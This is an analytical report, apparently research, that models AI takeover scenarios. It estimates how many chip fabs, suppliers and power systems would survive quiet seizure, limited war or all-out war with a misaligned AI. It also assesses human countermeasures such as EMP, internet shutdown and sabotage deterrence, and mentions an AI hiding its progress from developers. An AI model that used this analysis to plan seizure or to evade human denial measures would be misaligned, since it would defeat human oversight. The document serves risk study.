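The earthquakes make fabs look sturdier than they would be in a war, because TSMC builds for earthquakes and its engineers practise for them. Samsung's Texas fab lost only its utilities, for a few days, but took about six weeks to return to normal. At Renesas, smoke and soot spread far beyond the burned area, and workers had to clean the whole room before restarting production. A missile that hit one corner of a fab would probably cause a stoppage more like the one at Renesas than those after the two earthquakes, and replacing EUV machines would take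 much longer than replacing the machines Renesas lost.

### The helium and gas shock of 2026

The 2026 war that damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf also disrupted the fabs' suppliers, without damaging the fabs. After the fighting began in late February, shipping largely stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the way out of the Persian Gulf. In March, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that produces about a third of the world's helium. Qatar said fully restoring the complex would take at least three years, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

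Taiwan was badly exposed to the 2026 helium crunch. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of Taiwan's imports of rare gases, the group that includes helium, in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. For helium alone, The Asia Group puts the Gulf's share at 69 percent of Taiwan's supply and 55 percent of South Korea's. In March, a column in The Star warned that chip output might need months to recover.

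Chip output didn't fall noticeably. In April TSMC's chief financial officer said the company had several suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no near-term effect (Business Recorder, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). Ten weeks into the helium shortage, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. GlobalFoundries, a large American contract chipmaker, expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin per quarter (TechInsights, *The Chip Insider*, 2026). In November a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had still not heard of any company shutting a plant, although one of the three suppliers to a Minnesota fab had restricted its deliveries.

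Buyers had found other sources. By July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). This happened even though China had temporarily banned its own helium exports on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*) interprets as a sign that Beijing expected a long shortage. By October spot prices had tripled, CBS News reports. AI chips are profitable enough to absorb the increase, and The Asia Group expects chipmakers to outbid other users if helium runs short. The consultant Phil Kornbluth told Marketplace that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait reopened (*Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with a three-year repair unless Ras Laffan could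 supply enough helium while still partly broken.

Taiwan's fuel supplies also held up. The closure disrupted almost 20 percent of the world's trade in liquefied natural gas, according to The Business Times' *Asia's energy infrastructure should be stress-tested like banks*. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's supply was stable in July and consumers had noticed little. That month Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, warned that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy, and the economy ministry dismissed the concern, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Saudi Arabia later failed to deliver its September and October oil cargoes because of a bombed pipeline. The state oil company bought replacements on the open market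 and described oil and gas supplies as "assured" to the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Taiwán afirma que su suministro de gas y petróleo está "asegurado"* (2026). The ministry and the company both have reasons to sound calm, but a power shortage at TSMC would have been hard to hide. The price of gas for power stations rose by more than 70 percent, which added NT$71.1 billion to the state power company's fuel bill between March and August, according to UA.News' *Taipower forecasts fuel costs to rise by more than NT$160 billion*.

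Something similar happened in 2022, when Russia's invasion stopped neon production in Ukraine. Ukraine had supplied about half the neon chipmakers use. Neon prices rose several times over, but the fabs kept running.

Both cases are good evidence that chipmakers can survive the loss of one large supplier of one material. They had stocks, money and other sellers, and ships could still reach them. A war against an AI could remove all four at once, and the events of 2022 and 2026 don't show how long a fab would last without them. Analysts seem to overestimate the damage from a shortage of a single material, but a shortage of many materials at once remains untested.

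### Disabling the fabs to keep them from an invader

Some strategists want to ensure that China could not use the fabs even if it captured Taiwan. In *Broken Nest* (2021), published in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. China would gain an island without its most valuable industry, which might deter it from invading. In 2023 Seth Moulton, a member of the US Congress, mentioned a threat to blow up TSMC as an idea under discussion. Taiwan's defense minister answered that his forces would not tolerate it.

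Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the report, ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines off remotely. Neither company has publicly described how this would work.

Critics object that destroying the fabs would be unnecessary. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its fabs depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The head of Taiwan's intelligence service made the same argument that year. Others doubt that threatening to destroy the fabs would deter China. Bloomberg Economics notes that every Chinese leader since Mao Zedong has made unification a central goal, which suggests that China would want the island even without the chips. Destroying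 Taiwan's largest company would also hurt the people the threat is meant to protect, so they might not carry it out.

These objections apply differently when the invader is an AI. China would capture the fabs but not the foreign suppliers, while an AI that defeated all of humanity might hold both, so an intact fab would be useful to it. Destroying or disabling the fabs would therefore matter more than in a war over Taiwan. A remote lock would be weaker than demolition, which would delay the AI by years. The lock leaves the machine whole, and a victor that controlled the manufacturer, or could write its own software, might eventually unlock it.

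### What the loss estimates leave out

Studies of a Taiwan war measure a year's lost output in a market economy. An AI's losses would differ in several ways.

Existing chips would keep working if Taiwan's fabs closed. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and would normally reach 330 a year later, in line with recent growth. If Taiwan made 62 percent of the new chips and its fabs closed for the year, the total would reach about 187. If Taiwan made 90 percent, which is probably closer to its actual share of AI chips, the total would reach about 123. The AI would lose most of a year's growth and make less progress, but it would still end the year with more computing power than it had at the start.

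The AI might also use older chip designs. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, does about a third as many calculations per second as the H100 and draws a little over half as much power, so it needs about 1.8 times as much electricity for the same work. SMIC makes chips of roughly that generation without EUV machines. An AI with plenty of electricity could rely on such chips for a long time, so losing the most advanced fabs would slow it less than one would expect from the 62 percent figure. It would still need memory and packaging, and few firms outside East Asia could supply either.

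An AI would need fewer customers than a market economy does to keep chip factories running. Phones brought in roughly 30 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and a victorious AI could use that capacity to make AI chips instead. Much of the $10.6 trillion loss in the war scenario comes from falling share prices, broken trade and idle car plants rather than ruined equipment.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. No study counts how many machines a war would wreck. A market economy also recovers because firms bid for scarce parts and thousands of experienced engineers know how to restart a fab. An AI that lost those engineers might struggle to run even an intact fab.

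### How long a new fab takes

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Two recent projects fit that range. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started large-scale production at the end of 2024. Its first Japanese fab, which makes simpler chips, took about two years and eight months from groundbreaking to production. In both cases, TSMC had governments eager to help, working suppliers, and its own engineers from Taiwan.

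After a war, chipmaking machines would probably be scarcer than buildings. ASML has delivered more than 300 EUV machines, and TSMC says it operates more than half of those installed worldwide. If a war destroyed 150, ASML would need about three years to replace them at 50 a year, even if it sold to nobody else. If the war also destroyed ASML's own factory, someone would have to rebuild it before ASML could start replacing the machines.

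### Figures for the three test cases

As with the data centers, an intact fab that has no electricity or photoresist at the ceasefire counts as surviving.

| Component and test case | Surviving fraction | Plausible range | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs, quiet seizure | 0.97 | 0.80 to 1 | Two months |
| Fabs, limited war | 0.65 | 0.30 to 0.95 | Three years |
| Fabs, all-out war | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.60 | Five years |
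| Suppliers, quiet seizure | 0.98 | 0.85 to 1 | One month |
| Suppliers, limited war | 0.80 | 0.40 to 1 | Two years |
| Suppliers, all-out war | 0.30 | 0 to 0.75 | Five years |

If an AI took control quietly, a few owners or engineers might damage or lock machines before they lost control of them. A two-month stoppage would be longer than the one after the Texas blackout and shorter than the one after the Renesas fire.

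In a limited war, an estimated 65 percent of the world's advanced chip capacity would still be working at the ceasefire, assuming that half of Taiwan's and a tenth of everyone else's is out of action. Some damaged fabs could restart within months, as the Renesas plant did, but ruined ones would need replacing, and the three-year recovery estimate allows for that. An AI would have no particular reason to attack Taiwan, so the fighting might miss it altogether, which is why the upper end of the range is so high.

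An estimated 21 percent or so of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity would survive an all-out war, assuming that a tenth of Taiwan's capacity survives both fighting and demolition and two-fifths survives elsewhere. Replacing the EUV machines in the lost fabs would take about five years at ASML's recent pace.

The supplier figures are the least reliable in the table. An average is misleading when only one firm makes a machine, because that firm is either working or not. The 0.80 for a limited war is best read as a rough chance that the supplier hardest to replace is unharmed, not as a forecast that every supplier loses a fifth of its output. Nobody has ever had to rebuild ASML or Zeiss from nothing, so the five-year figure in the last row is a guess.

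The recovery times for fabs and for the companies that make their machines each assume that the other still works, so the two can add up. New fabs cannot install machines until someone is making them again. After an all-out war that ruined both, chip output could take eight years or more to return to its old level.

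## What would happen to the electricity supply

The estimates for data centers and chip factories assumed that both would have electricity. The best evidence on whether they would comes from Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power system. Those attacks have left Ukraine with between a fifth and a third of its prewar generating capacity, depending on the estimate, and with long daily outages, but the grid still works.

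### How a grid works and fails

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what users take at every moment. The generators all run in step, at 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country. They slow down when demand exceeds supply and speed up when supply exceeds demand. Operators keep the frequency steady by raising or lowering output. If they run out of reserves, they cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

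Automatic switches disconnect a line or a generator when its current, voltage or frequency leaves the safe range. The remaining equipment then has to carry more load, which can push the next line or generator past its own limit. This cascading failure can black out a whole country within minutes. But the switches also protect the equipment from damage, so most of it still works afterwards.

Restarting the grid after a total blackout is slow because most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. Operators begin with the few stations that can start on their own, a procedure called a black start. Each of these supplies a small area, called an island. Operators add customers and other stations step by step, and join the islands once their frequencies match.

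Transformers raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near the user. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one to order for a specific place in a network. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at about two and a half years. The Asia Group cites a Bloomberg estimate of three to five years, which also covers switchgear. Both figures are for peacetime, with every factory running. An outage can end within a day if switches have only tripped, but it could last for years if large transformers are ruined.

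### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut off all demand on the national grids of Spain (25,638 megawatts) and Portugal (5,900 megawatts). The cascade of failures took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. An expert panel found no single cause. Oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators in Spain all contributed, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first blackout on the continental grid in which generators dropped out one after another while the voltage rose.

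By 15:30, three hours after the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began, Spain was running eight islands, which are sections of grid powered separately from each other. Some of the first attempts to restart plants without outside power failed, and some lines tripped repeatedly, but operators had restored the whole Portuguese transmission system by 00:22 and the Spanish one by 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest. They couldn't have done that in under 16 hours if the cascade had wrecked many stations or transformers. It also helped that Spain could reconnect to the rest of the European grid, which was still working.

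For an estimate of war damage, such a blackout is a delay of less than a day, not a loss of equipment.

In 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed transmission lines across Puerto Rico. The storm cut off power to 1.6 million customers, and full restoration took nearly a year, according to *Energy System Resilience*, an International Energy Agency study of Ukraine's experience.

### Ukraine's losses since 2022

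Ukraine has lost far more than power lines. The first five figures below come from the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025), two of them by subtraction or addition. The January figure comes from the IEA's later study, and the August figure comes from the energy minister, as reported by Aris (2026) in *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*.

| When | Generating capacity available |
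|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | About 38 GW |
| After the first year of war | About 19 GW |
| After the strikes of spring 2024 | 12 GW |
| Before the winter of 2024/25 | About 15 GW |
| Before the winter of 2025/26 (forecast) | 17.6 GW |
| Mid-January 2026 | About 11 GW |
| August 2026 | About 12 GW |

The figures may not all count the same stations. The IEA's 38 GW includes only stations that operators can turn up on demand, while the minister, Denys Shmyhal, starts from 54.5 GW. The 12 GW left in August is 32 percent of the IEA's figure and 22 percent of his.

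The worst season for Ukraine's electricity supply was the winter of 2025/26. Russian strikes damaged or destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had before the winter, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW. In mid-January, demand was 18 GW and supply fell about 7 GW short.

Ukrainian households went without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, or 22 percent of the year. The IEA reports that some areas, including Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours or more a day in January 2026. In early December, outages in Kyiv and the surrounding region lasted up to 20 hours a day (Дунина, 2026, *20 часов без света — еще не предел*).

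Yet the national system did not collapse that winter, as *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) points out. Operators kept demand in line with supply by cutting customers off on an hourly schedule, though they didn't always succeed. On 31 January a cascading failure spread across seven regions and into Moldova, OSW reports.

### How repair kept pace

Crews reconnect customers much faster than they rebuild power stations. In November 2026 DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, restored power to nearly 8 million households, more than in any earlier month of the war, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record*. The record also reflects how much damage there was, and DTEK has had to repair some facilities dozens of times.

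Damaged power stations take months or years to repair. In Ukraine, about 1.4 GW net returned to service between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Winter Outlook 2025/2026* (2026). By early April, crews had restored more than 4 GW of the 9 GW damaged during the winter, Shmyhal announced (Kyrychenko, *Ukrainian energy workers restore more than 4 GW of generation*, 2026). The government aimed to have 6.2 GW back before the next heating season (Delo.ua, *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*). In August, Shmyhal told parliament that crews had repaired 4.8 GW, Ekonomichna Pravda reported. If the April and August figures count the same work, repair slowed sharply once crews had dealt with the easier damage.

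Meanwhile, Russian strikes knocked out another 2 GW between spring and August, according to Aris, so after months of repair Ukraine had only about 1 GW more than at its January low. Russia destroyed one thermal plant in 2024, and drones severely damaged it again in September 2025, soon after it came back. The DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, expects shortages in 8 percent of the hours between November 2026 and March 2027 if the weather is mild and Russia destroys little more, and in 68 percent if attacks intensify, according to UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter*.

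Some causes of repair delays would end with the fighting. In Ukraine, crews have to stop work at every air-raid alert, as DTEK explains in UA.News' *DTEK Explains the Increase in Power Outages in Kyiv*. Other causes would remain, such as incompatible equipment. Many transformers that foreign utilities donated did not fit Ukraine's network without further engineering, though two large ones from Lithuania worked at once because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltage levels.

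Ukraine also had help that the winner of a world war might not have. OSW estimates that imports from neighboring countries covered about 20 percent of its electricity use last winter. Foreign partners paid for much of the gas Ukraine bought.

### What a victor could still use

Some of the capacity Ukraine lost is in Russian hands, and much of that may still be intact. IES (2026), a Polish research institute, puts Ukraine's prewar capacity at 41 GW. In March 2026 about 13 GW of it was in operation, strikes had completely destroyed 9.5 GW, and 6.5 GW was badly damaged. Subtracting the destroyed and badly damaged stations leaves up to 25 GW, or 61 percent, physically usable on both sides of the front. IES also puts about 16 GW in occupied territory, which must include some of the wrecked stations, because otherwise the operating, wrecked and occupied capacity would add up to more than 41 GW.

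The relevant figure for an AI that had defeated everyone would be 61 percent, since no front line would cut it off from the rest of the plants. This is an upper limit, because outsiders know little about the state of the occupied plants.

In Ukraine, small power sources fared much better than large ones. Russia damaged or destroyed more than half of the country's centralised capacity but only 7 percent of its distributed capacity, such as rooftop solar panels and small gas units, according to the IEA. Small units are harder to find and quicker to replace.

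### How much electricity an AI would need

Data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. World demand was 31,779 TWh, according to the think tank Ember, whose figures appear in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Generation was practically the same, since the output and share of renewables in TaiyangNews' *Ember* imply about 31,750 TWh. The data centers' share was therefore

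485 ÷ 31,779 = 0.015,

or 1.5 percent. If all other demand stopped, an AI could lose 98 percent of the world's generation and still run every data center. World generation grew by over 850 TWh in 2025 alone, according to IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), which is well above what all data centers used.

Data centers' share of the world's electricity is uncertain, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that the Energy Institute, an industry body, estimates their use at 788 TWh. That would be 2.5 percent of the world's electricity.

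Running all the world's AI computing at full load would take roughly 1.2 percent of world electricity generation (0.7 to 1.9 percent across Epoch AI's confidence interval). The sites on Epoch AI's map would draw 20.4 GW at full load and hold about 45 percent of the world's AI computing power, so all AI computing would draw about 45 GW if the rest is equally efficient. World generation averaged about 3,600 GW in 2025. The 1.2 percent figure will soon be out of date. If AI's demand doubled every year while generation stayed the same, AI's share would reach about 10 percent in three years.

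This covers only the electricity needed to run existing chips. An AI that wanted new ones would also have to power the fabs, their suppliers, and the mines and factories those suppliers depend on. Industry uses roughly two-fifths of the world's electricity. Any people the AI relied on would need water, heat and food, which also take power to provide.

### Why the world total misleads

Most of the world's surviving electricity would be too far from the AI sites that need it. American sites, with 72 percent of AI computing power, would need about 32 of the 45 GW needed worldwide. The United States generates roughly 4,400 TWh a year, or 500 GW on average, so these sites would use about 6 percent of its electricity, five times the world share. A single 1 GW site needs the output of a large nuclear reactor delivered to one spot, so surplus power on another continent can't supply it.

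Even within one country, power may not reach the places that need it. In October 2025 the IEA warned that Russian attacks were increasingly cutting off Ukraine's well-supplied west from the east, which was short of power. A year later Shmyhal said damage to high-voltage networks made it hard to send electricity between regions, according to UNN's *In Kyiv, the connection of additional electrical installations will be expedited*.

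A grid that served only data centers would also be hard to run. High-voltage lines that carry little current push the voltage up, and large power stations cannot run for long at a few percent of their output. The AI would probably have to break the network into islands around its data centers, like the ones Spanish operators created in the first hours after the blackout. An island has few backup stations, so one fault can shut it down.

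Coal and gas power stations also need regular fuel deliveries. Coal stations usually hold enough for weeks, but gas-fired stations depend on a steady flow through pipelines or, in Taiwan, on tankers. In the Texas blackout of 2021, power cuts shut down gas wells and processing plants, which reduced the gas supply to power stations and made the power cuts worse. Nuclear reactors can run for 18 months to two years between refuelings. Renewables, which produced 33.8 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, mostly need no fuel, but wind and solar output varies.

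Ukraine's fuel supply held up better than its power stations. Strikes cut gas output by 40 to 60 percent at one point in October 2025, but output for the whole year fell by only about 7 percent, according to OSW. Ukraine had lost its only working refinery, but its imports of petrol and diesel rose by 8.3 percent in 2025 and approached a million tonnes a month in December and January as people ran generators. If a war shut refineries and ports everywhere, countries could not replace lost fuel with imports.

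Power plants need staff and spare parts too. The IEA found that Ukrainian companies kept going partly because they employed trained engineers and already had critical equipment on site. Until robots can do that work, an AI would need such workers to cooperate.

### Power plants beside the data centers

Some AI developers, especially in the United States, have put gas turbines beside new data centers because connecting a large site to the grid can take years. Some also add large batteries or solar farms. A site with its own power plant can keep running if the grid fails, but usually not if its fuel supply is cut off.

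| Power source | Typical running time without resupply |
|---|---|
| Batteries that bridge the gap until generators start | Minutes |
| Large battery installations | Two to four hours at full power |
| Diesel generators | One to three days |
| Gas turbines | Hours after the pipeline loses pressure |
| Solar panels with batteries | Years, with less output in winter and bad weather |

A site could buy larger fuel tanks or more batteries to run longer without the grid, but the quantities soon become very large. A 1 GW site running entirely on diesel would burn about 5,000 tonnes a day, or about 15 percent of Ukraine's daily petrol and diesel imports last winter.

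Solar power needs no fuel deliveries but takes a lot of equipment. A 1 GW data center uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. In a sunny place it would need about 4.5 GW of panels, covering around 100 square kilometers, and about 16 GWh of batteries for the hours without sun. Ukraine's largest battery complex, spread over six sites, stores 0.4 GWh. Few AI data centers have nearly enough panels and batteries, so most sites with their own turbines would stop within a day or so of losing their gas.

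An AI in control of a site could make its fuel last longer by running only some of the chips. At a tenth of full power, three days of diesel would last a month, though cooling and other fixed loads would shorten that.

### Figures for the three test cases

This section gives two estimates each for power stations, grid equipment and fuel. One is the share of the whole system that would survive. The other is the share of the data centers' prewar demand that the surviving equipment could meet if the AI supplied them first. Plausible ranges are in brackets.

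| Component and test case | Whole system | Recovery time | Part serving data centers | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations, quiet seizure | 0.99 (0.95 to 1) | One month | 0.99 (0.95 to 1) | Days |
| Power stations, limited war | 0.80 (0.55 to 0.95) | Two years | 0.95 (0.70 to 1) | Three months |
| Power stations, all-out war | 0.45 (0.15 to 0.80) | Seven years | 0.80 (0.30 to 1) | One year |
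| Grid equipment, quiet seizure | 0.99 (0.90 to 1) | One month | 0.99 (0.90 to 1) | Days |
| Grid equipment, limited war | 0.70 (0.40 to 0.95) | Three years | 0.75 (0.40 to 0.95) | One year |
| Grid equipment, all-out war | 0.25 (0.05 to 0.65) | Eight years | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.80) | Three years |
| Fuel supply, quiet seizure | 0.98 (0.85 to 1) | One month | 0.99 (0.90 to 1) | Days |
| Fuel supply, limited war | 0.80 (0.50 to 0.95) | One year | 0.90 (0.60 to 1) | Three months |
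| Fuel supply, all-out war | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.75) | Four years | 0.70 (0.25 to 0.95) | One year |

In a quiet seizure the main risk is that staff walk out or damage equipment once they understand what has happened.

China and the United States generate nearly half the world's electricity. The limited-war figure for power stations assumes that the fighting disables two-fifths of the two countries' capacity and little elsewhere, leaving about 81 percent of the world total. Ukraine lost more than half of its capacity in one winter, but crews had repaired much of it by spring. Data centers need so little of the world's electricity that the surviving stations could nearly always supply them if the power lines still worked.

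Recovery times for grid equipment depend on how fast factories can make transformers. A large transformer lasts about 40 years, so factories replace roughly 2.5 percent of the stock each year. If the network also grows by 3 percent a year, they make about 5.5 percent of the stock annually. Suppose a limited war disables 30 percent of the network's capacity, and half of that needs new transformers. Replacing them would take the factories' entire output for almost three years. In an all-out war the loss would be about 75 percent, partly because an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could damage equipment far from any target. If three-fifths of that loss needed new transformers, replacing them would take about eight years, and longer if the war had also damaged the factories.

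Sending the remaining power to data centers first would make up for lost power stations better than for damaged grid equipment, because humans at war with an AI would probably attack the lines that feed it. The AI could still recover faster than the grid as a whole by taking transformers from cities it did not want to supply. Some would not fit, as Ukraine found with donated equipment, and moving transformers that weigh hundreds of tonnes requires working roads, railways and crews.

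The fuel figures are the weakest. Ukraine's experience suggests that fuel networks recover within months when suppliers elsewhere are intact, but the Qatari gas complex that Iran struck in March 2026 needs at least three years to recover. The limited-war estimate assumes that most of the damage resembles Ukraine's. After an all-out war, coal stocks, reactors and renewables would keep some data centers running while crews reopened mines and pipelines.

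## What humans might destroy on purpose

Most of the damage estimated so far comes from fighting, and a careful AI might avoid some of it by choosing its weapons and targets well. It has less control over what humans destroy to deny it resources. A small example is the reported plan to disable Taiwan's most advanced chipmaking machines before an invader could use them. Against an AI, governments might do the same to data centers, or black out whole regions. The added loss depends on what humans could destroy and whether they would go through with it.

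### Electromagnetic pulse

The most detailed public study of such measures is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND. It concerns an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival. It covers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. Vermeer examines an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that fight the rogue AI. He leaves out power cuts to data centers because they are local, and missile strikes on computing or power infrastructure because they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

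A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground produces a burst of electromagnetic energy but causes no blast damage below. Its radiation knocks electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field deflects them, which creates the pulse. The fast part of the pulse creates high voltages in wires and circuits, and a slower part drives currents through long power lines. Vermeer focuses on the fast part because it does the most harm to electronics. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per meter, it would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, which could ruin small components connected to it, and longer wires pick up more energy.

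One burst can affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of South Korea, gets more than three-quarters of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bursts. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

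15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 bursts.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, so the one-centimeter antenna would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded because of how they are built. The damage would also be patchy. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* explains that a pulse could destroy one device and spare an identical one a few meters away because the two face slightly different directions. A pulse could therefore black out a region while leaving most of the AI chips there working.

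Vermeer argues that a pulse attack would make sense only if four conditions all held:

- **Enough damage.** The pulse would have to disable much of the equipment the AI relies on. Nobody can be sure of that without setting off a real one.
- **Enough weapons.** Vermeer assumes that the United States could cover one country's data centers, but a global effect would probably take hundreds of bursts.
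- **More harm to the AI than to humans.** If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the attack could cripple the human side and leave the AI able to continue.
- **No nuclear retaliation.** Without prior agreement, other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike.

He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, and where the targets are known, he would rather cut power to a cluster of data centers or a region. The CSIS paper gives less weight to retaliation, and suggests that a high-altitude burst, which kills nobody directly, could be less likely to cause a large escalation than a nuclear explosion on the ground. But it considers one state attacking another. The attack Vermeer describes would damage the territory of every nuclear power at once, so his fear of retaliation is better founded in this case.

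### The dispute over the grid

Even if an electromagnetic pulse didn't damage the chips, it could stop them by cutting off their electricity. Engineers disagree about how much of the grid would fail.

The optimistic estimate comes from a three-year study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2019), which American utilities fund. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* reports that a pulse could cause a regional collapse, but that the research does not support predictions of a national blackout lasting months or years. EPRI found that the slow part of the pulse could collapse voltage across several states or more, but that no scenario brought down the whole American grid.

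The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, academic and industry specialists, criticized EPRI's study in OTH Journal. EPRI estimated that the pulse would damage or disrupt protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines, at about 5 percent of the places where transmission lines end, or 15 percent with a stronger pulse. The task force thinks the real share could be far higher. EPRI's relays malfunctioned at 15 to 80 kilovolts, whereas a congressional commission had found problems at 3 to 5. EPRI also assumed a single weapon and a slow pulse only 41 percent as strong as the commission recommended planning for. The critics add that the 2003 North American blackout, which cut off more than 70,000 megawatts, began with trees touching power lines. EPRI expected relay faults at thousands of points at once to cut off only about 40 percent as much load.

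The two sides disagree about test results and field strengths that outsiders cannot easily check. In an all-out war, it matters more that EPRI's study covered only one burst and only the transmission system. EPRI's Randy Horton warned in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a pulse "would hit everything", including power stations. The study's reassuring result is reasonable evidence about a single burst but weak evidence about dozens. The earlier estimate that a quarter of grid capacity would survive an all-out war has a range of 5 to 65 percent, which is wide enough to cover both views.

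### Denial that leaves the equipment intact

Humans might shut down the internet to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer doubts that this would work, because the internet has few central points of failure and the firms that carry its main traffic are spread over many countries. The United States has more influence over the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are based there. But people need the names more than an AI does, because an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic could still move over private links and satellites.

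Even a successful shutdown of the internet would not remove existing copies of the AI, and humans would have to hunt for them offline. The shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, payment systems and industrial controls that depend on the internet.

Vermeer thinks the AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. One kind would copy itself from machine to machine and use up computing power that the rogue AI could otherwise use. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Such a tool might need so much independence to win that humans could lose control of it too.

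These measures could affect who wins, but they would add little lasting damage, because a victorious AI could reconnect the networks and wipe the hostile software.

### Threats of sabotage between states

Governments also have reasons to prepare attacks on each other's data centers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country with sole control of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could dominate every other country. Rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, each has a reason not to rush to build a superintelligence. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

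Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI projects are easy to sabotage. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centers and the chip supply would take money and time that developers would rather spend competing.

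The proposal would also keep data centers exposed to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could take as a drastic escalation. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the proposal also includes building data centers in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. If states followed this advice, humans could more easily deny an AI the use of their data centers.

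Countries might prepare to destroy each other's data centers anyway. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that rivals will target clusters of data centers, as they listed airfields and missile silos during the Cold War. The Gulf strikes of March 2026 showed that drones can put data centers out of service. But Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese sites will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

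Sabotage that would deter a rival state might matter little to an AI. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a sabotaged country could rebuild its data centers or move its training elsewhere. A few months' delay might still be enough to stop a rival from getting far ahead. An AI that had won a war would have no rival to fear, so the same delay would matter much less to it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any deterrence based on sabotage would be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

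### Whether leaders would give the order

Leaders can only act on a danger they notice. Wildeford and Delaney observe that AI development is gradual and has no equivalent of a missile launch, so there is no obvious point at which to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the step to watch for is fully automated AI research, which would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, according to most projections. That may be enough warning about a rival company or state, but a misaligned AI would have reasons to hide its progress even from its own developer. If it seized power quietly, humans would learn of the danger too late to destroy infrastructure on a large scale. In an open war, this problem would not arise because both sides would know they were fighting.

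Humans may still be unsure whom they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which players spent two hours as the American president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents were responsible, have spread around the world and have begun taking control of factories.

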